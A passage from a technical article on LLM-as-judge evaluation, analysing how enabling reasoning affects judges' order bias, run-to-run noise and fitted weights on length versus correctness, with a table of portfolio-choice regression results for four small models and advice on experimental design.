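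Even if reasoning makes a judge more repeatable, its verdicts may still depend on the order of the two responses. In the audit, Qwen3-8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of those pairs when the responses were swapped, and on 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

An analyst can separate noise from the order effect by making several calls in each order. Let p₁ be the probability that A wins when it comes first and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. If calls are independent and ties are not allowed, then for each pair

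swap disagreement − average run-to-run disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

Both sides expand to p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂. For example, suppose reasoning cuts swap disagreement from 17% to 9% and run-to-run disagreement from 10% to 2%. The gap between the two rates is 7 percentage points both before and after, so all of the improvement came from less noise, and order matters as much as it did before. Jayarao and colleagues sampled verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, so some of their improvement may also have come from less noise.

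Measuring both kinds of disagreement on 100 pairs, with five calls in each order, takes 1,000 calls with reasoning on and another 1,000 with it off.

### What reasoning does to the fitted weights

If reasoning only makes verdicts more decisive, it multiplies every weight by the same number, as less noise would, so their ratios stay the same. But reasoning may also change the ratios, because a judge that answers immediately may miss a subtle error that it would find by working through the problem. If the correctness scores come from a reliable outside source, finding more errors raises the fitted weight on correctness relative to length, even if the judge penalises each error it finds by the same amount as before.

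In one RewardBench test, Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse response in each pair. Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same on 83.5% of pairs with thinking on and 73.9% with it off. The judge may give length less weight relative to correctness when it thinks, but less noise in its verdicts could also explain the difference.

No published study appears to have fitted feature weights to judgments of response quality with reasoning on and off. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report such a comparison for economic choices. They asked four small models to choose between two investment portfolios, with and without an explanation first, and fitted

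log-odds(first portfolio) = κ · (Δμ − β · ΔR) + α

Δμ is the difference in expected return, in percentage points, and ΔR is the difference in risk, measured as the variance plus the squared expected return. The scale κ multiplies both features, β is the weight on risk relative to return, and α is the order term. α/κ is how many percentage points of return the first slot is worth when the risk measure is held fixed. In the table, the number before each arrow is for direct answers, and the number after it is for answers given after an explanation.

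| Model | Order term α | Scale κ | Risk ratio β | Value of first slot, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

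When the models explained first, the scale rose in all four, as it would if explanations made choices more decisive. But the order term grew in size by more than the scale did in every model, and in one it also changed sign. The ratio β fell by more than 40% in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma and Qwen, so explaining first did more than multiply all the weights by the same factor.

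Some of these changes may have causes other than reasoning. Asking for an explanation means rewording the prompt, and rewording alone can change β. Without an explanation, Llama's β was 0.0091, 0.0002 or 0.0058 depending on the wording, and its value with an explanation lies within that range. Qwen's order term can also change sign without reasoning: it was 0.30 on one set of portfolios and about −1.0 on randomly drawn sets.

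When a judge explains first, the log-odds read after a single explanation can overstate its preference. Suppose a judge writes an explanation favouring A on 60% of calls and B on the other 40%, then follows its explanation with 99% probability. The log-odds of answering A are either 4.6 or −4.6 after a single explanation, and they average 0.92 over many calls. But A wins 59.8% of calls, which is only 0.40 in log-odds. If Buchanan and Foster read the log-odds after one explanation, part of the increase in κ and α could reflect how firmly the models follow their own explanations. For a reasoning judge, it is safer to count verdicts over repeated calls in each order and fit the regression to those counts.

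To test whether reasoning changes a judge's priorities, an analyst can collect verdicts on the same pairs with reasoning on and off, using the same feature scores for both. The analyst fits weights to the verdicts without reasoning, then uses them to predict the verdicts with reasoning, adjusting only a common multiplier and the order term. If this predicts verdicts on new prompts as well as a fit with all weights free, there is no sign of changed priorities. Log loss is a better measure than accuracy for this comparison because quite different weights can predict mostly the same winners, as Cao and colleagues found.

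If the free weights predict better, the analyst should describe the reasoning judge separately rather than reuse weights from a cheaper run without reasoning. When a model decides whether to reason, some of its verdicts come from the reasoning judge and some from the non-reasoning one. Sorting the verdicts by reasoning length does not separate the two groups cleanly, because Ebadian and colleagues found that the length depends on display order. Where the provider allows it, the analyst should explicitly set reasoning on or off for every call.
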